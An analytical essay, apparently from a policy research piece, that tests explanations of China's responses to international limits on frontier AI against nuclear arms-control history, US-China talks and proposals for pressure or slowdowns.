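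China's main condition for joining nuclear disarmament was that the two superpowers cut their arsenals first. Chinese officials have not yet asked the United States to slow its AI developers first, though they do ask it to supply chips. An American offer to slow down might not bring China into an agreement, because China did not join nuclear disarmament even after the superpowers had cut far more than the half it had asked for in 1982.

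## What the cases share, and the rival explanations

China has accepted most of the AI texts that required little of it, and no government has publicly offered it a limit that would clearly have slowed its developers. The table compares the AI cases with the nuclear ones. Its third column covers only the capability in which China was trying to catch up.

| Case | China's response | Would it have slowed China? | Did anyone offer a binding limit? | What fits best |
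|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Wrote it | No | No | Almost anything, though the attack on export controls suits a trailing power |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | No | No | Almost anything |
| Testing plan at Bletchley, 2023 | Had no invitation | Slightly | Not to China | Nothing, since China had no choice to make |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Attended, protested about chips | No | No | Parity or ordinary bargaining |
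| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Not as written | No | Distrust of other governments' standards |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Hardly | On this one use only | Shared interest |
| Military AI texts, 2024 and 2026 | Did not endorse | Possibly, in some weapons | No | Great-power caution or distrust |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Hardly | No | Fear of accidents |
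| Military decisions, Shenzhen, 2026 | Has not confirmed | Unclear | Unclear | Too little to judge |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Refused | Yes | Yes | Parity, or the quarrel with Moscow |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Joined | No | On exports only | Standing abroad |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Signed, stopped acknowledged tests | Yes | Yes | Reputation, and designs that were good enough |
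| Three-way nuclear talks, 2020–2026 | Refused | A freeze would; a high ceiling would not for years | In general terms only | Parity or secrecy |

The AI texts that China accepted fit the parity hypothesis but hardly test it, because none of them made China choose between catching up and reaching an agreement. China faced that choice only over the nuclear test bans. It rejected the 1963 ban and accepted the one in 1996.

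The wording of the texts and who wrote them explain China's AI record about as well as the gap does. China signed vague texts that other governments had drafted, but it accepted specific ones only when it had negotiated them directly with Washington. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is too uncertain to count as evidence either way.

### How much a signature can tell us

An event is evidence for one explanation only if it would have been less likely under the others. The table below compares three possible explanations of China's conduct: it puts parity first, it avoids binding limits at every stage, as great powers often do, or it is willing to accept a fair limit now. A fair limit is one that slows both countries, that each can check without exposing its secrets, and that Washington would itself obey. Each number is an illustrative probability of the event if the explanation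 is true.

| Explanation | China signs a costless declaration | China refuses a fair limit while behind | China accepts the same limit once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity comes first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Great powers avoid binding limits | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| China would accept a fair limit now | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Suppose we start by giving each explanation a probability of one third. After an event, we multiply each probability by the chance of that event and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If China signs a declaration, the probability of the parity hypothesis becomes

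0.90 / (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.95) = 0.327

One signature therefore lowers the probability from 33.3 percent to 32.7 percent. Four would lower it only to 31 percent, even if we counted each as independent evidence. That would overstate their weight, because a government that has signed one such text will probably sign the next.

If China refused a fair limit, the probability of the parity hypothesis would rise to 43 percent, and the probability that China is willing to accept fair limits would fall to 14 percent. But the probability of the great-power explanation would also rise to 43 percent, so we still could not tell whether China had refused because it was behind. We would learn more if China accepted, because the parity hypothesis would then be 11 percent likely, and it would be 78 percent likely that China is willing to accept fair limits.

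To separate parity from a general dislike of limits, someone would have to repeat the offer after China had caught up. If China refused while behind and accepted once level, the probability of the parity hypothesis would reach 64 percent and that of the great-power explanation would drop to 11 percent. Different starting assumptions would change these figures, but signing an agreement that requires China to give up nothing will always be weak evidence if China would probably sign under every explanation.

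### How few offers there have been

As far as the public record shows, nobody has made China a fair binding offer on frontier AI. China could have accepted the following American proposals without delaying any training runs. According to The Straits Times, Bessent has proposed exchanging testing practices and setting up an incident channel as part of the dialogue with Beijing. Even the channel is not yet a clear obligation, because public statements don't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the September talks, American officials also floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves", according to a Reuters report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

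Bessent has nevertheless spoken as if China had already refused. On 8 September 2026 he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may be right, but he was making a prediction, and a government that acts on it will never find out whether it is true.

American executives came closer to making an offer than their government did. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI in an essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made similar calls that weekend. Amodei said that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. On 14 September Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

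Guo's reply hardly counts as the missing refusal, because a Chinese government willing to accept a fair limit might well have given the same answer. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports, so China would have had to slow down while under controls meant to preserve the American lead. Guo did not say whether China would slow down on other terms. Nor could Amodei commit his own government, and Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

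### Great powers avoid limits whether ahead or behind

If great powers dislike binding limits whatever their position, we don't need China's lag to explain its conduct. The best evidence comes from the United States, which is in the lead. On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he did not want to do anything that could destroy its potential. Any government might give that reason, whether it was ahead or behind.

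Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, explains how competition could make both sides behave alike. Each government fears that safeguards at home would let its rival win, so both hold back from regulation and leave international coordination to "toothless declarations". On this account, Washington and Beijing should often refuse the same things, as they did with the military AI declaration in A Coruña.

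China can look more willing to accept limits on AI than it is because it talks so much about international rules. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that at the previous year's APEC summit, Xi promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization as a body that could set governance rules, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. The organisation China then founded cannot force any developer to limit its work, so Xi's proposal and the US refusal had much the same effect on frontier AI.

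Trump's personal dislike of regulation may be weak evidence of how leading powers behave in general, but Biden's government did not propose a binding limit in Geneva either, although it signed the texts from Bletchley and Seoul. The two presidents had very different views of AI, yet neither presented China with a proposal that would have required a significant concession.

The great-power explanation accounts less well for the limits that great powers have accepted. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers in 1972, and China stopped its acknowledged nuclear tests in 1996. A theory that limits are rare is consistent with both cases, but it does not predict when the next one will occur. The parity hypothesis is at least testable, since its prediction is right for 1972 and wrong for 1996.

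### Foreign inspection and restraint at home

Beijing may object less to restraint than to foreigners verifying it. During the nuclear test ban negotiations, China fought to make inspections harder to approve, and it still prefers to give notice of missile launches voluntarily. It also restrains its own AI companies, which suggests that it doesn't put speed above everything.

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how far this control reaches. Chinese law requires both providers and users of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability. The government can also move quickly against chatbots designed to make people emotionally dependent on them. When Meta tried to buy the Chinese AI company Manus, the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving the country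 while they investigated, and eventually blocked the deal. These limits are binding because companies that obey them do less than they otherwise would, and Beijing imposed them without waiting for parity.

But these limits apply to what models say, which products companies may sell and who may own them. None of them caps training compute or model capability. Wang, a human rights researcher, also writes that the state has aimed since 2017 to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and steers companies, banks and research institutes towards that goal. The Chinese government restrains AI where it might weaken the party's control and otherwise promotes it. The domestic rules therefore show that Beijing will place some burdens on its developers, but not that it would accept slower progress.

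China's small orders for Nvidia's H200 chip are weaker evidence of self-restraint. Bessent mentioned them in an interview that The Straits Times reported, but did not say Beijing had told companies not to buy. Even if Beijing did discourage purchases, it would have been giving up compute in the short term to become independent sooner. That fits the parity hypothesis well enough if the aim is parity in chips as well as in models.

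Fear of inspection also does not easily explain why China refused the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The treaty required no inspectors, because other countries could detect the tests it banned from a distance. Nor did anyone ask China to let inspectors in at the ministers' meeting in Seoul or the summits on military AI. So fear of inspection cannot explain every refusal, though it could easily become the main obstacle if the two governments ever discussed a cap on compute.

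### Distrust of the other side

A government can want a limit and still refuse it because it expects the other side to cheat or to use the limit against it. The reaction to Amodei's essay is good evidence of such distrust. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. A few days before the essay appeared, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI. Given this distrust, China might have been suspicious of almost any American proposal.

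Distrust also explains why China cares who writes a text. The Center for American Progress discusses a post from around the start of September in which the state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for AI talks. The conditions were that China and the United States distinguish real security threats from mere competition, and that Washington prove any rules would apply equally to American companies. CCTV argued that the United States should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. A government can make such demands to avoid negotiating, but it can also make them because it doubts that its rival will keep its side of the bargain.

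China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, six months after the United States had sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan. It can hardly have trusted Washington then, but it could rely on seismic monitoring to detect tests. Distrust seems to block agreements mainly when neither side can check the other's compliance, as Coe and Vaynman's model implies, and neither side can check compliance with most limits on AI.

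### A different view of the danger

Chinese leaders may also think that the danger does not justify a burdensome limit. Wang argues that for Beijing, ideological control and regime security are central to "AI safety", so an official who sounds alarmed may be worried about what a chatbot says about Taiwan. Leaders also face little public pressure to be more cautious. Wang cites a KPMG survey in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. She warns against taking the result at face value, because the government censors criticism and has dismantled the independent groups that might organise opposition.

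Official concern seems to be growing. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Singer thinks both countries now recognise that they need to take the most extreme risks seriously. If they do, China's position could change while the gap stays the same.

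The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests a self-interested reason. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about the Chinese companies it controls. If so, Beijing should want restraint in the United States above all. But the same report notes that Chinese officials and experts use "loss of control" in many senses. KPBS reports that a top security official also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. His concern about the technology doesn't necessarily mean he wants to develop it more slowly.

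Another possibility is that China is not racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, China might give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence, even while refusing a cap that affected the models it is building now. The parity hypothesis would still apply to those models, but not to superintelligence.

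### Would a wider lead bring China to terms?

McGuire largely agrees with the parity hypothesis about why China will not negotiate now, but draws a very different conclusion about what Washington should do. If a trailing power refuses limits because it expects to catch up, the leader can either wait for that to happen or convince the trailing power that it never will. McGuire wants to convince China through a campaign of "maximum pressure" that would close the gaps in export controls and more than double the American lead.

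McGuire expects Beijing to see American AI as a profound threat once the American lead is wide and growing fast, and so to settle for modest constraints on it. He thinks Beijing would also be more likely to comply, since it would fear that superior American models could detect cheating and help Washington retaliate. He considers two other ways to get China to agree, and rejects both as gambles. Washington could loosen export controls and hope that China behaved well once it had caught up, or it could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

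The parity hypothesis and McGuire's argument can both be true. A trailing power may welcome limits when it has no hope of catching up, refuse them while it is closing the gap, and consider them again once it is level. Japan had almost no hope of catching up in 1922, and the Soviet Union was roughly level by 1972. China's position in AI is between those two, so either view implies that it would refuse serious limits today.

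The early nuclear record counts against McGuire's argument, however. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world from 1945 to 1949, a wider lead than export controls are likely to produce, and Stalin responded by building his own. For maximum pressure to work, Chinese leaders would have to believe that the gap was permanent, and tighter controls give them more reason to build a chip industry that could close it. Abiri also argues that leads in AI don't last, because the methods spread quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That measure can exaggerate how far China has caught up, but even partial progress could keep Chinese leaders hoping to close the gap.

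A wider lead could also make Washington less interested in a deal, just when maximum pressure had made China willing to negotiate. McGuire assumes that the United States would still accept modest constraints when it was far ahead and China had little leverage. But Trump refuses to accept any now, when the lead is about eight months, and one reason he gives is preserving that lead.

The effect of a wider lead on verification is harder to judge. Gan's model of a pause supports McGuire, because a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up in secret and needs less monitoring. But a weaker China would have more to fear from inspectors, who might discover how dependent it was on foreign chips. Fear of American models might help deter cheating, but McGuire does not explain how those models would find a hidden training run.

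Rendall and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a state losing ground may act desperately. They warn that a weaker state might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, and that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would soon gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that this is the most likely outcome, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. The danger would be greater if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also note that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries could already end up fighting. McGuire wants China to see American AI as a profound threat to its security, but a government that felt so threatened might not negotiate.

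### Offering terms now, or signing nothing

Other analysts think Washington should find out what China would accept at the present gap. Singer wants a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He opposes easing export controls in return for safety promises and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. He also wants the US government to work closely with frontier AI companies, so that American officials do not give away secrets they fail to recognise. His proposal could build useful habits, but it would require no real sacrifice from China, so China's acceptance would be little evidence of how it would respond to a binding limit.

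The Center for American Progress goes further. Before the September talks, it proposed that American officials ask outright whether China was open to ways of slowing AI development when a genuine security threat arose. It listed five possible results:

- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a working group on how to slow frontier AI, with a date for its next meeting
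- a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control

By the end of September, the two governments had agreed on an incident channel and planned another round of talks, but they had not agreed on a working group on slowing AI. Neither government has reported a shared definition or a commitment to slow down.

According to the think tank, CCTV's post also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is one of the clearest Chinese hints of interest in a real rule, and Washington could ask about it. The report also argues that the United States already largely meets the demand for rules that apply to American companies. That seems optimistic, because the federal licensing system it describes is secret and the outside audits required by an Illinois law don't begin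 until January 2028. Chinese officials could reasonably ask for better proof.

Two other groups oppose signing any agreement. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, supports regular talks but opposes enforceable limits, arguing that a side that kept them would fall behind one that cheated or left. It cites Japan, which withdrew from the naval treaties in the 1930s after the other navies had spent years building to the agreed limits. But Japan had to give two years' notice, and by then the treaties had already restrained battleship building for over a decade.

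R Street's example of cheating is stronger. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In the same period, it reached rough nuclear parity and accepted the SALT I limits, which satellites could check. Feeling equal to a rival does not make a government keep a promise that nobody can verify. If the same is true of AI, waiting for China to reach parity would not by itself produce an agreement worth having.

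In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg start from China's lag and reach nearly the opposite prediction from McGuire's. They think China wants AI arms control precisely because it is behind. They expect that American companies would obey the rules while the party made sure Chinese companies did not, which would close the gap.

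If Dodge and Hochberg were right, Beijing should have proposed limits on frontier AI, but it has not proposed any that would bind American developers. It should also have welcomed the September calls for a slowdown, since any delay in the United States would have helped Chinese developers catch up. Instead, the foreign ministry complained about fear-mongering. But Dodge and Hochberg expose a weakness in the likelihood example above. If China might sign a binding limit and then ignore it, signing would be strong evidence of willingness only if China also accepted some way of checking its compliance.

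### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what would change China's mind.

| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| China accepts a cap that slows only American developers but refuses one that slows both | Parity |
| China refuses both, and refuses again once level | Great powers avoid limits |
| China accepts a limit that others can check from outside but refuses the same limit with inspectors | Fear of inspection |
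| China accepts a rule after American companies have proved that they obey it | Distrust |
| China's position changes after a serious AI accident while the gap stays the same | A changing view of risk |
| China becomes readier to accept limits as the American lead grows | McGuire's maximum pressure |

Washington has already begun something like the test McGuire wants. The limits on renting chips abroad, announced in November 2026, could widen the gap during 2027 if officials enforce them. If China became more willing to discuss binding limits, McGuire's argument would gain a good deal of support. If China hardened its position or spent more on its own chips, he would have to explain why more pressure would work better. A serious accident in the same year would make the result harder to interpret, because either the accident or the wider gap might have changed China's mind.

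Washington could test the parity hypothesis before the gap changes by making different kinds of offer now. A cap that slowed only American developers would distinguish the hypothesis from most of its rivals, but no American president is likely to propose one. Mandatory testing before release is more realistic. Each government could test its own country's models by an agreed method, with American companies going first, so China would not initially have to trust a promise or admit inspectors. China's acceptance would not disprove the parity hypothesis, because the rule would probably delay Chinese developers only slightly. A refusal would be more informative, because it would be hard to explain by distrust, objections to inspection or fear of falling far behind.
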